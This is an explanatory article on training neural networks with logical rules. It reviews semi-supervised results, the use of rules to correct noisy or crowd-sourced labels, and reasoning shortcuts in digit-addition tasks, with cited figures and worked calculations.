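Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows items of clothing, which are harder to tell apart. Xu and colleagues reported even clearer gains there. In 2022 other researchers ran semantic loss on both datasets again. Yang, Lee and Park (2022), in *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators*, wanted a comparison for their own method and got much lower figures. These are the results for Fashion-MNIST:

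| | 100 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only (Xu and colleagues) | 69.45% | 78.12% | 80.94% | 89.87% |
| Ladder network (Xu and colleagues) | 81.46% | 85.18% | 86.48% | 90.46% |
| Semantic loss (Xu and colleagues) | 86.74% | 89.49% | 89.67% | 89.81% |
| Semantic loss (Yang and colleagues) | 70.0% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 87.3% |

On MNIST with 100 labels, Yang and colleagues got 85.3% with semantic loss, compared with 98.38% originally. With 100, 500 or 1,000 labels, their figures for semantic loss are within about half a point of the original figures for using no rule.

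They used the same layers but trained in larger batches and on a different schedule, and they don't discuss the gap. Their networks also scored lower with every label available, so part of the difference doesn't come from the rule. They didn't report results for a network trained without the rule, so it's unclear how much semantic loss added in their setup. The original results may well be correct, but a gain of 17 or 20 points is unreliable when it can shrink this much under another training schedule. Xu and colleagues warned that their method is sensitive to how well the underlying network performs.

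Their third dataset was CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. With 4,000 labels, semantic loss raised accuracy from 77.13% to 81.79%. The researchers did only one run because they had limited computing resources. They compared their gain of 4.66 points with the ladder network's 2.93 points, from a slightly different baseline. They also acknowledged that virtual adversarial training, which doesn't use logic, had by then passed their result by 5 points. That method trains a network to keep its prediction under the small change to an image that would disrupt it most.

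Fischer and colleagues tested DL2, which turns comparisons between numbers into a loss, with somewhat more informative knowledge. They used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups such as people and trees, and extended their rule about the combined probability of the human classes to every group. The rule lets the network split its probability between "boy" and "man" but penalises splitting it between "boy" and "bicycle". The researchers kept the labels for a fifth of the training images and applied the rule to another three fifths.

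The share of test images that satisfied the rule rose from 74.80% to 90.85%, while accuracy rose only from 45.20% to 47.40%. A confident prediction satisfies the rule even when it picks the wrong group, so rule satisfaction can rise without accuracy improving. The baseline network never used the unlabelled images, so some or all of the 2.2-point gain in accuracy could come from making predictions more decisive, which entropy regularisation would also have done. Fischer and colleagues didn't test this or report how much accuracy varied between runs.

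### When every image has a label

When every training example was labelled, adding semantic loss changed accuracy by +0.02 points on MNIST, −0.06 on Fashion-MNIST and −0.04 on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the network's size, which lets it fit the training images almost perfectly. Once the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, the semantic loss is only about 0.002, which leaves almost nothing to correct.

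The same reasoning applies to any rule that the labels satisfy. If a network reproduces all the labels, it also satisfies every such rule on the labelled examples, so the constraint loss on them is zero. A rule can therefore help only through unlabelled examples, or when the network can't fit the labels.

### Answers with many parts

Xu and colleagues tested that last possibility on two harder tasks. They used fully labelled data and small networks for both, because they wanted to see the rule's effect rather than beat the best published results.

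In the first task, the network had to find the shortest path between two points on a 4 × 4 grid with a third of its connections missing. The network produced 24 yes-or-no outputs, one for each connection, and the rule required the chosen connections to form a path between the points. Of the 1,600 examples, 60% were used for training.

The second used the sushi preferences of 5,000 people. Given how a person ranked six kinds of sushi, the network had to predict how they ranked four others. Its 16 outputs were statements such as "tuna is in second place", and the rule required them to form a complete ranking.

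| | Grid, no rule | Grid, semantic loss | Sushi, no rule | Sushi, semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer correct | 5.62% | 28.51% | 1.01% | 13.59% |
| Answer valid | 6.99% | 69.89% | 2.72% | 55.28% |
| Single outputs correct | 85.91% | 83.14% | 75.78% | 72.43% |

(The share of valid paths on the grid is slightly lower here than in the later comparison with semantic probabilistic layers.)

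The ordinary loss scores each output separately, so it barely penalises a path with one connection missing, even though that path no longer links its endpoints. If errors on the 24 connections were independent, 83.14% accuracy on each would make only about 1% of whole paths correct. The actual figure is 28.51%, so the errors must cluster in the same paths. As on the Warcraft maps, a wrong answer tends to be an entirely different path, so accuracy on single connections can fall while far more whole paths are correct.

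Accuracy on single outputs is especially uninformative for the sushi rankings. In each ranking, only four of the 16 statements are true, so answering "no" to all 16 would score 75%, and the network without the rule scored 75.78%. It also got fewer whole rankings right than the 4.2% expected from picking one of the 24 possible rankings at random.

The rule increased the share of valid answers much more than the share of correct ones. On the grid, valid but wrong paths rose from about 1% of answers to 41%. That may be a disadvantage for some users, because a program can detect a broken path more easily than a complete path that is wrong.

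These gains do seem to be robust. Yang and colleagues also repeated the grid experiment with semantic loss, and got 30.75% of paths right.

Ordinary entropy regularisation can't replace the rule here, because it doesn't distinguish valid from invalid answers. Suppose a network gives probabilities of 0.6 to "the red lamp is on" and 0.6 to "the green lamp is on", when at most one lamp can be on. The easiest way to become more certain is to raise both probabilities towards 1, which favours the forbidden combination. Ahmed, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization*, therefore calculate the entropy only over the allowed worlds, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. In the lamp example these are "only red" at 0.375, "only green" at 0.375 and "neither" at 0.25. Lowering this entropy favours one of the three, while semantic loss removes probability from the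 forbidden world.

They tested the combination on four tasks with structured answers. In one, a semi-supervised task, the network extracted entities and their relations from text, with a rule about which kinds of entity can stand in each relation. They report that predictions became more accurate and more often valid. In tasks like these, logic adds a benefit that a general preference for decisive predictions does not.

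### Learning with no labels at all

Some rules constrain the answer so tightly that a network can learn from them without labels. In *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, Stewart and Ermon (2017) filmed someone throwing a pillow across a room and trained a network to predict the pillow's height in each frame. They trained it without the true heights, using only the knowledge that the height of a falling object follows a parabola whose curvature depends on gravity.

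The program fitted a parabola of the right curvature to the network's predictions for every five consecutive frames. The loss was the total distance between the predictions and that curve. After training on 65 throws, the network predicted heights in new images that had a correlation of 90.1% with hand-measured ones, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on measured heights.

The same idea nearly failed on videos of a man walking. The rule was that he moves at a constant speed, so his position should follow a straight line over time. But a network that always gives the same position also produces a straight line, and Stewart and Ermon found that training always led to such a network. A constant position didn't satisfy the rule for the pillow, because gravity requires a curve.

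They solved this by rewarding the network for positions that varied within a sequence. The network could then increase its reward without limit by outputting larger numbers, so they also penalised positions outside the range from 0 to 10. With both terms, the correlation was 95.4%. A network trained on labels reached 99.8% on the training frames but only 80.5% on the test frames, so it had largely memorised the 11 short sequences. The 95.4% is somewhat inflated because the researchers first rescaled each sequence's predictions to fit the true positions as well as possible.

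Their third experiment used a logical rule. In a set of computer-generated images, the video game character Mario appeared whenever Peach did, while two other characters came and went at random. One network had to detect Peach and another Mario, using only "if Peach, then Mario". Answering "yes" to both on every image satisfies this, so the researchers added three terms to the loss:

- Each network should give the same answer for an image and its mirror image.
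- The answers should vary from image to image.
- The three combinations that the rule allows should occur about equally often.

Even these allowed a wrong solution in which the second network reported Mario correctly whenever Peach was present, and otherwise reported him exactly when he was absent. Stewart and Ermon excluded this by making each network base its answer on one small region of the image, since a single region can show that a character is present but not that he is absent from the whole image. The networks then described all 128 test images correctly. Removing any of the three terms made training fail.

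Most of the useful knowledge in this last experiment was in the additions rather than the rule itself. Choosing the additions took time and required some idea of what the right answers would look like. But Stewart and Ermon point out that this work, unlike labelling, doesn't grow with the number of images.

Such additions are unnecessary when the rules determine the answer completely. Fischer and colleagues trained a network to predict the distance from one point in a graph to every other point, using 300 random graphs with no distances labelled. Their constraints required the starting point to have distance 0, the distances of neighbouring points to differ by at most 1, and every other point to be one step farther than some neighbour. Together, these constraints define the shortest distance. The network's mean squared error was 0.103, close to the 0.090 of a network trained on the true distances.

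Sudoku is similar, because a proper puzzle has only one solution. Yang and colleagues turned the rules into thousands of short clauses, such as "these two cells are not both 9". Their method rounds each prediction to 0 or 1 and checks every clause. Rounding has no useful slope, so the method treats the slope as 1 when it calculates corrections. This technique is called a straight-through estimator.

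A network trained with the rules on 56,000 puzzles without solutions solved 93.7% of new puzzles when it filled in one cell at a time, starting with its most confident prediction. The same network trained on the solutions solved 23.3%, perhaps because training with the rules directly rewards simple deductions. On harder puzzles, with 17 to 34 digits given, the network trained with the rules solved 27.4%.

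In a semi-supervised version with a different network, adding the rules and 30,000 unsolved puzzles to 30,000 solved ones helped about as much as adding 30,000 more solved ones. In a further test with full labels, the gain from the logical clauses shrank as the training set grew from 30,000 to 60,000 puzzles. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that a network can eventually learn simple deductions from the solutions.

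Few real labelling problems are like Sudoku or graph distances, where the input and the rules determine the answer. An ordinary program can usually compute the labels for such problems, so people don't need to supply them. The pillow example is more typical of practical problems, because no program could calculate the pillow's height without first finding it in the picture.

### Methods that use no logic

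Semi-supervised learning has moved on considerably since 2018. An influential method is FixMatch, from 2020, which combines the network's own predictions with altered copies of each image. *UniMatch V2* (2024), which builds on it to label every pixel of an image, describes the procedure for an unlabelled image in this way:

1. The program makes a mildly altered copy, for example by flipping the image, and a strongly altered one, for example by distorting its colours as well.
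2. The network classifies the mild copy. If its highest probability is above a threshold, that class becomes the image's pseudo-label. Otherwise the image is left out.
3. Training then adjusts the network to predict the pseudo-label on the strongly altered copy.

The network is more often right about the mildly distorted copy, but would learn little from it. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.97 there, the loss for the label "cat" is only 0.03. If it gives "cat" just 0.55 on the strongly distorted copy, the loss is 0.60, and training teaches the network to recognise the cat despite the distortion.

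FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, while semantic loss had reached 81.79% with 4,000. The networks differ, so not all of that gap is due to the training method, but it is far larger than any gain from a rule on this dataset. The poor result for self-training in 2018 is also weak evidence about newer forms of the method, because the MNIST test excluded the kind of altered image copies they depend on.

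FixMatch also depends on knowledge that people supply. Someone has to decide that flipping a photograph or changing its colours leaves the object the same, and such an assumption can be false, since rotating a 6 can turn it into a 9. This knowledge is about which changes to the input don't matter, whereas a logical constraint is usually about which outputs can go together. Stewart and Ermon used both kinds of knowledge when they required the same answer for an image and its mirror image.

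Developers can now also start from a network that has already learned general visual features from a very large image collection. Such a network can often separate cats from dogs without any labels for the task, and some models can classify everyday photographs from the class names alone. With few labels or none, developers can therefore get much better results than they could in 2018. A shortage of labels is still a problem mainly for specialised material, such as unusual medical scans.

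A rule like "exactly one class" probably adds nothing to these pseudo-labelling methods. Each pseudo-label is already a single class, so training towards it satisfies the rule. A rule that connects several outputs is more likely to help, because pseudo-labels for different objects or pixels can contradict one another.

Recent experiments with richer rules show large gains, but over a weak baseline. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) tests NeuPSL, which combines neural networks with a form of fuzzy logic. With labels for 5% of the training data, NeuPSL improved handwritten digit recognition by more than 20 points in tasks based on addition and Sudoku. With 10% of the labels on a route-finding task, it raised the share of unbroken paths by more than 25 points. The gains were largest when the fewest labels were available. Each comparison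 was with a network trained only on the labelled examples, as in the DL2 experiment, so the results don't show how much the rules would add to pseudo-labels, altered copies or pretrained features.

A fair test would give two systems the same pretrained network, labels, unlabelled images and tuning effort, and add the rules to only one. None of the comparisons from Xu, Fischer, Yang or the NeuPSL researchers does this, so they don't establish that logic adds any benefit to a strong modern method. *Logic-induced Diagnostic Reasoning for Semi-supervised Semantic Segmentation* takes a more promising approach because it uses logic to improve pseudo-labels rather than replace them. Its system, LogicDiag, uses known relations between categories to find conflicting pseudo-labels, identifies which are likely to be wrong, and corrects them before the network learns from them.

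## Can rules correct wrong labels?

A large enough network can fit almost any labels, including wrong ones. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites reports that 8.0% to 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are wrong, and notes that the usual ways of preventing overfitting don't solve the problem. A rule can help if a wrong label conflicts with another label or with something else the network predicts.

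### Which errors a rule can detect

The survey by Giunchiglia and colleagues includes the rules that every shark is a fish and that no shark is a trout. If an annotator labels a picture of a shark as both "shark" and "trout", the labels break the second rule. If the annotator mistakes the shark for a trout and chooses "trout" and "fish", the labels satisfy both rules, so checking them against the rules doesn't reveal the mistake.

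Even when a rule does detect a conflict, it doesn't show which label is wrong, just as it couldn't for the moving traffic light. Suppose an annotator has ticked both "shark" and "trout", and let s and t be the network's probabilities for them. With semantic loss and a weight of λ = 1, the total loss is

−log s − log t − log(1 − st)

This loss depends only on the product st and is lowest when st = 0.5. It is the same at s = 1 and t = 0.5 as at s = 0.5 and t = 1. At λ = 9 the best product falls to 0.1, but the loss is still the same whichever of s and t is lower. Which one falls therefore depends on the other training pictures. If many correctly labelled sharks look like this one, training on them keeps s high, and t falls.

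What the network learns from other pictures can also reveal a wrong label that breaks no rule by itself. Suppose the annotator ticked only "trout", and training treats the blank for "shark" as unknown. If the network has learned to give "shark" 0.8, and s stays at that value, t settles at about 0.63 instead of rising to 1. But in a dataset with one label per picture, ticking "trout" also means "not a shark", so the data loss lowers s and the conflict disappears. Rules are therefore more useful against wrong labels when each example has several connected labels, or when the label is a combination of simpler facts.

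### Wrong sums

Digit addition is a task of the second kind. In an experiment from *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), networks learned from pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. The researchers replaced a fraction of the sums with random numbers from 0 to 18, then tested the networks on correct sums:

| Share of sums replaced | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
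|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 93.5% | 87.9% | 82.5% | 52.7% | 8.8% |
| With the addition rule | 97.2% | 95.8% | 94.5% | 92.9% | 46.4% |
| With the rule and a model of the noise | 96.6% | 96.0% | 95.6% | 94.1% | 73.2% |

With 60% of the sums replaced, the plain network lost 41 points and the one with the rule lost four. A pair showing 3 and 5 with the label 14 breaks no rule, since 14 is a possible sum. The plain network predicts the sum directly from both images, so it can memorise 14 for that pair. With the rule, the network can fit the label only by misreading a digit, such as reading the 3 as a 9. Training on other pairs that contain a similar 3 discourages that misreading, and the wrong labels among them favour many different digits.

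The third version also assumes that some labels are random. If the network's digits give the labelled sum a probability of p, and a fifth of the labels are random, the label's probability is

0.8 × p + 0.2 × (1/19)

When p is 0.001, the slope of the loss with respect to p shrinks from −1,000 to −71, so a label that looks badly wrong has much less influence. When p is 0.9, the slope barely changes. The system learned the share of random labels from the data.

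This noise model made little difference until most of the labels were random, and it isn't specific to logic. Song and colleagues describe a similar extra layer for ordinary networks, which learns how often each true class is given each wrong label. The plain network in the DeepProbLog comparison had no such layer, so the comparison probably overstates how much of the robustness requires the rule.

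### Training towards a corrected answer

Some methods use the rule to work out a better answer and then train the network to predict that answer, instead of adding a penalty to the loss. Constraint-driven learning is an early example. Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2007) used it in *Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning* to find the author, title, date and other fields in academic citations. Their statistical model, trained on 30 labelled citations, assigned part of one citation's title to the author field. When they added the rule that a new field can begin only after a punctuation mark, the same model labelled the citation correctly.

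The method repeats two steps. First, a program labels a pool of unlabelled citations by searching for the answers with the highest score, which is the model's own score minus a penalty for each rule violation. It then retrains the model on those answers and mixes the result with the original model to keep training from drifting too far. Unlike the self-training that did badly on MNIST, this method relabels every example in each cycle, so later cycles can correct early mistakes.

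The penalty grows with the number of labels that would have to change to satisfy the rule. Several repairs may be equally small. If a sequence must consist of ones followed by zeros, a single change could turn 11101000 into either 11111000 or 11100000. Chang and colleagues therefore kept the 50 best answers for each example and trained on all of them, so that one arbitrary repair wouldn't bias the model. They report that the method outperformed ordinary semi-supervised training, but it corrected mistakes in the model's own guesses and left the human labels unchanged.

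*Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010) develops posterior regularisation for models with hidden variables. The method works with probabilities instead of a list of best answers. It requires the constraints to hold in expectation, meaning on average over the model's probabilities, so individual outcomes can still break them. For example, if two lamps each have an independent 50% chance of being on, the expected number of lit lamps is one. A rule that exactly one lamp is lit therefore holds in expectation, although both are lit a quarter of the time.

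Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, adapted this idea to neural networks. They look for probabilities that stay close to the network's own but violate the rules less. The solution is a simple formula, known as a projection:

corrected probability ∝ network's probability × exp(−C × violation)

The violation runs from 0 to 1, C sets the strength of the rule, and ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the network gives a film review a 0.6 chance of being positive and a 0.4 chance of being negative. "Positive" breaks a rule completely, while "negative" satisfies it. With C = 1, "positive" falls to 0.6 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.22 and "negative" stays at 0.4, so after rescaling "negative" has a probability of 0.64. With C = 6, the value Hu and colleagues used, that probability rises to 0.996.

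In this method, the corrected probabilities are called the teacher and the network is called the student. Training moves the student's predictions partly towards the given label and partly towards the teacher, which the program recalculates after every update. The teacher's share of the loss starts at zero and rises during training, because an untrained network produces poor answers even after correction.

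This balance determines whether a rule can overturn a wrong label. Suppose someone has mistakenly labelled the review "positive", and C is still 1. If the label and the teacher have equal weight and nothing else affects this example, the network settles at a probability of 0.79 for "positive". If the teacher has 90% of the weight, it settles at 0.16. The network would settle at the same probabilities if the label were correct but broke the rule.

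Hu and colleagues' main rule for reviews says that a sentence of the form "A but B" has the same sentiment as B. The network judges the sentiment of B, so if it misreads B, the rule pushes the whole sentence toward the wrong sentiment. On a standard set of film reviews, they reported that accuracy rose from 87.2% to 88.8% for the student, and to 89.3% when they also applied the projection at prediction time. They added no errors to the benchmark's labels, so the experiment didn't directly test learning from noisy labels.

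### A repeat with a hundred runs

The gains turned out to depend on chance. Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, first trained the basic network a hundred times, using labels for whole sentences, and got accuracies from 83.5% to 87.2% depending only on its random starting point. They then ran Hu and colleagues' code a hundred times for each version and averaged the results:

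| | All sentences | "A but B" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 87.7% | 80.3% |
| Trained towards the teacher | 88.0% | 82.2% |
| Projection at prediction time only | 88.7% | 89.6% |
| Both | 88.8% | 89.1% |

Nearly all of the benefit came from applying the rule to the trained network's predictions. The network learned little of the rule from training towards the corrected answers, which suggests that this procedure may not work well for repairing training labels.

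The researchers also tried ELMo, which represents each word using a language model trained on a large amount of other text. With labels for whole sentences only, ELMo raised accuracy from 86.0% to 88.9% without any rule. Adding the projection then made no significant difference.

Nine people rated each test sentence that contained "but" or a negation. Their average rating contradicted the dataset's label for 15 of the 447 sentences and was exactly neutral for another 10, so even a standard benchmark contains doubtful labels. The projection helped most on ambiguous sentences, and it slightly lowered accuracy on the "but" sentences where the raters agreed most strongly.

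### Randomly changed labels

In *Logic Tensor Networks for Semantic Image Interpretation*, Donadello, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2017) tested wrong labels more directly. They used about 10,000 photographs with boxes drawn around whole objects, such as cats, and their parts, such as tails. Their system had to name the contents of each box and identify which boxes showed parts of which others. Under the rules, each object could have only certain parts, a whole object could never be part of another, and a part could have no further parts.

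They randomly changed the object labels on 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the training boxes and reversed the "part of" label for the same share of pairs. Accuracy fell less with the rules than without them, and the gap widened as the errors increased. These results cover only indoor objects, the group where the system did best on clean labels. For animals and vehicles, an ordinary object detector without the rules scored slightly higher.

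Rules catch random label changes more easily than many human mistakes. Changing a cat's tail to "wheel" breaks the rule about cat parts, and most of the 59 possible labels would also break a rule. A person is more likely to confuse two similar objects that have the same parts, which breaks no rule. However, rules would catch one human error that Donadello and colleagues describe as common, in which annotators confuse "part of" with "has" and make the cat a part of its tail.

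The experiment compared the system only with a copy of itself that had no rules. Both versions received an existing detector's scores for every class as input, which may have given them some protection against wrong labels.

### Labels from a crowd

Researchers often pay several people to label each example and then combine their answers. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Noisy Crowd Labels with Logics*, added rules to this process in a system called Logic-LNCL. It starts from a majority vote and then repeats these steps:

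1. Train the network on the current estimate of the correct labels.
2. Estimate how often each annotator confuses each label with each other label.
3. Combine the network's prediction with the annotators' answers, giving reliable people more weight.
4. Apply the projection to the result, and mix the corrected and uncorrected versions to form the next estimate.

Suppose the network gives a review a 0.6 chance of being positive, and an annotator who is right 80% of the time labels it negative. The weight for "positive" is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the weight for "negative" is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the probability of "negative" is 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73. If a rule also favours "negative", the projection with C = 1 raises this to 0.88.

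Chen and colleagues tested the system on about 5,000 film reviews labelled by 203 people, and on about 6,000 sentences in which 47 people had marked the names of people, places and organisations. The majority vote was wrong for 11% of the reviews. The name task was harder, and the annotators' F1 scores ranged from 18% to 89%. F1 combines the share of true names that someone finds with the share of marked names that are right. For the reviews, the system again used the rule about "but". The rules for names restricted which labels can follow one another. For example, a word labelled as continuing an organisation's name must come after another word of the same name.

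| | Reviews: test accuracy | Reviews: training labels recovered | Names: test F1 | Names: F1 of recovered training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 78.1% | 88.6% | 53.9% | 67.3% |
| AggNet (models each annotator, no rules) | 78.5% | 91.6% | 60.1% | 75.0% |
| Extra network layer for annotators, no rules | 78.3% | 88.3% | 62.2% | 76.7% |
| Logic-LNCL | 78.9% | 91.8% | 62.7% | 79.1% |
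| Logic-LNCL, rules also used at prediction | 79.2% | 91.8% | 64.1% | 79.1% |
| Trained on correct labels | 79.3% | 100% | 73.0% | 100% |

For the reviews, the rule improved the recovered labels by 0.2 points over AggNet, or about ten sentences out of 5,000. There was little room for improvement, because even perfect labels gave a test accuracy of only 79.3%.

The rules helped more with names, raising the F1 of the recovered labels by four points over AggNet and the network's own score by 2.6 points. But modelling the annotators had already added 6.2 points over the majority vote. The best method without rules was the older CRF-MA, for which Chen and colleagues quote a published F1 of 62.6%. The network trained with rules beat that by only 0.1 points, or by 1.5 points when the rules were also applied at prediction.

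On the test sentences, 66.5% of the marked names were right, compared with 61.7% for AggNet, but the share of true names found was almost the same (59.3% against 58.6%). This fits the limits of what rules can detect. A rule about the order of labels can catch a name with an impossible beginning, but it cannot catch a name that the annotators missed entirely or a company that they labelled as a place throughout, because those label sequences are valid.

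### Rules in place of labels

When the labels are bad enough, it may be better to ignore them. Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Interrogation*, trained a model that handles both images and text to answer questions such as whether one object is to the left of another. They asked each question twice, the second time changing the image or the wording in a way that had a known effect on the answer. For example, flipping the image left to right reverses the answer, while cropping it around the objects leaves the answer unchanged. One version of the training rewarded answers that matched the labels, and the other ignored the labels and rewarded pairs of answers that were consistent with each other.

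Ordinary training with correct labels reached 86.5% on four kinds of spatial question, and the version without labels reached 83.8%. The researchers then flipped a share of the true-or-false labels at random. With 10% of the labels wrong, ordinary training still had a slight lead, at 84.1%. It fell behind at 20%, with 82.6%, and dropped to 76.4% at 40%.

Consistency doesn't guarantee truth, because a model that got every answer wrong would be perfectly consistent. The method depends on the model being right more often than not before training, when it answered 60.6% of these questions correctly. A model can also be consistent by guessing. The model gave eight answers to each version of a question, and if a guessing model's answers are paired at random, half of the pairs will be consistent. The researchers therefore paired the answers so that as few pairs as possible were consistent, which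 cuts a guessing model's expected reward to about 0.2.

They argue that real errors cluster on difficult examples, so ordinary training would fall behind sooner than at 20%. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also didn't train on labels and consistency together, or use a training method designed for noisy labels. The experiment therefore doesn't show that rules can repair the labels, or that discarding the labels is the best option.

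### When the rule is wrong

Rules written by people contain errors too. Chang and colleagues' rules for labelling citations include "four digits starting with 19 or 20 are a date", which fails for a book called *1984*. They acknowledge that some correct labels break their rules, so they penalise violations instead of forbidding them.

Chen and colleagues also tested worse rules. For the reviews, they replaced "but" with "however", a weaker sign of a change in sentiment. Accuracy was 78.8%, slightly above the 78.5% without a rule. For the names, they allowed only one kind of label before each label. A word inside an organisation's name, for instance, could follow only the first word of the name, which excludes every name of three or more words. The network's F1 fell from 60.1% without rules to 50.7%. When they also applied the bad rules at prediction time, it fell to 1.2%.

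The rules lowered the F1 of the recovered training labels only slightly, from 75.3% to 75.1%, probably because several annotators' answers outweighed the rule during training. The test sentences have no annotator labels, so only the network's output could offset the rule at prediction time.

None of these three systems learns how much weight to give each rule, though that would be an obvious safeguard. Hu and colleagues leave it to future work, and Chen and colleagues set the weights by hand. Chang and colleagues could have learned theirs but chose not to, because they didn't want the data to "brush away" what people already knew. Noisy labels make that worry more serious. If a rule is always true but annotators' mistakes violate it in a tenth of the examples, a program trained on those labels will estimate that the rule is only 90% reliable.

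Data programming, the approach behind a system called Snorkel, treats rules as unreliable annotators. People write many small programs, called labelling functions, each of which suggests a label or abstains. One might label a review "negative" if it contains the word "boring". A statistical model estimates how accurate each function is and combines their outputs into training labels for an ordinary network.

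The accuracies can be estimated without any correct labels, from how often the functions agree. Suppose two functions choose between two equally common labels, are right with probabilities a and b, and make independent errors. They agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which means that

(2a − 1)(2b − 1) = 2 × (agreement rate) − 1

Three functions give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. If the first and second agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%, then their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%, provided each is better than chance. A function that is right only half the time gets no weight, which partly protects against useless rules.

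The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. If three functions all label text containing "boring" as negative, they will all mislabel "never boring", and their agreement will raise the model's estimate of their accuracy. Chen and colleagues note that researchers have already applied methods for combining human annotators' labels to functions like these, and they plan to test Logic-LNCL on them too. One set of rules would then correct the labels produced by another.

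### Robust training without rules

Most research on wrong labels doesn't use logic. Song and colleagues review 62 methods in five groups. The first group changes the network's architecture, as the noise layer does, and the second discourages the network from memorising. The third uses loss functions that limit the influence of any single example, and the fourth adjusts the loss according to how trustworthy a label seems. The fifth tries to select the correctly labelled examples and train mainly on those. Networks tend to learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, so these selection methods often treat an unusually high loss early in training as a sign that a label may be wrong.

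These methods also need help from outside the noisy data. According to *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization* (2026), existing approaches rely on knowledge of how the errors arise, a set of clean examples, a second network or pretrained features, and these are usually missing where robustness matters most. The paper proposes a way to do without them. A logical rule is another kind of outside help, and it can take less work to provide than clean examples, since writing down which labels can follow one another is easier than checking thousands of sentences.

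The two approaches should also catch different mistakes. Selecting examples by their loss can catch a label that disagrees with the labels of similar images, such as one shark labelled as a trout, even if the label breaks no rule. It fails when the error is systematic. If every annotator labels trams as buses, the network learns this as easily as it would learn the correct labels, and the mislabelled examples don't have unusually high losses. A rule that buses don't run on rails could expose the error if the network also predicts where the rails are.

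Of the experiments with rules described here, only Chen and colleagues' included a comparison with methods designed for noisy labels, and the rules improved modestly on those methods' results. DeepProbLog's results with wrong sums are much more impressive, but few real labels follow from simpler facts as strictly as a sum follows from its digits.

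## Can a network obey every rule and still learn the wrong concepts?

It can, because different concepts often lead to the same answer. In digit addition, where only the sum is labelled, a network that classifies a 2 and a 3 as a 4 and a 1 still outputs 5 and obeys the rule of addition. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Because the network gets every labelled answer right, a shortcut is harder to notice than vacuous satisfaction, where a network satisfies a rule by predicting that its "if" part is false.

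### Learning digits from their sum

DeepProbLog weighs every possible explanation of a label. Suppose two images show a 1 and a 2, their label is 3, and the network currently gives these probabilities:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Second image | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The network's best guess is 1 and 3, which add up to 4. The label allows four other pairs:

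| Pair | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 15% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 67% |
| 2 and 1 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 4% |
| 3 and 0 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 15% |

The total is 0.27, so the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to each digit's raw score is the digit's current probability minus the share of the total that comes from pairs with that digit in that position. Gradient descent therefore moves the probabilities towards those shares. For the second image, the probability of "2" rises from 0.3 towards 0.67, and that of "3" falls from 0.4 towards 0.15. The network begins to correct its mistake although nobody has labelled either digit.

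Abductive learning, which dates from 2019, trains on a single explanation instead. (Abduction means inferring what would explain an observation.) The program starts from the network's guess of 1 and 3, then searches for digits that add up to 3 and differ as little as possible from that guess. Both "1 and 2" and "0 and 3" change only one digit. If the program uses the network's probabilities to break the tie, it picks 1 and 2, then trains the network as if a person had supplied those labels. With a different measure of change, the program could have picked 0 and 3 and trained the network on two wrong labels.

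According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), abductive learning can be faster because it doesn't have to add up all the explanations, and its reasoning step doesn't need gradients. However, it gets stuck in poor solutions more easily.

Both methods rely on the probabilities the network already assigns. If it put all its probability on 0 and 3, that pair would have a share of 100% and neither method would change anything. If that reading is wrong, other pairs of training images have to reveal it. For example, a network that reads every 1 as a 0 can't get the right sum for a 1 and a 9 labelled 10, because no single digit added to 0 makes 10.

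### Pruning the possible explanations

A label is less informative when more combinations of concepts could explain it. If it records only that the largest of four digits is 9, there are 3,439 possible combinations of digits. *On Improving Neurosymbolic Learning by Exploiting the Representation Space* (Naik, Tsamoura and colleagues, 2026) proposes CLIPPER, which discards some of these combinations before each training step. The method assumes that two images probably show the same thing if a neural network represents them by similar lists of numbers.

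Suppose one pair of digit images has the label 8 and another has the label 2. Nine combinations of digits add up to 8. If the first images of the two pairs look nearly identical, they probably show the same digit. If so, that digit must be 0, 1 or 2, because the second pair adds up to 2, and only three combinations remain for the pair labelled 8.

Similarity can also mislead. If the same image resembles the first digit of a pair labelled 16, the digit must be 7, 8 or 9, which contradicts the previous conclusion and leaves nothing to train on. CLIPPER therefore chooses which similarities to use by solving an integer linear program, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables. The solution removes as many combinations as possible while leaving at least one for every example. An existing training method then uses the remaining combinations.

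Naik and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 16 benchmarks with three existing systems. These are some of the results for two of them, Scallop and Dolphin:

| Task | System | Accuracy without CLIPPER | Accuracy with CLIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three digits, 100 training examples | Scallop | 43.5% | 60.1% |
| Sum of three digits, all training data | Scallop | 99.1% | 99.1% |
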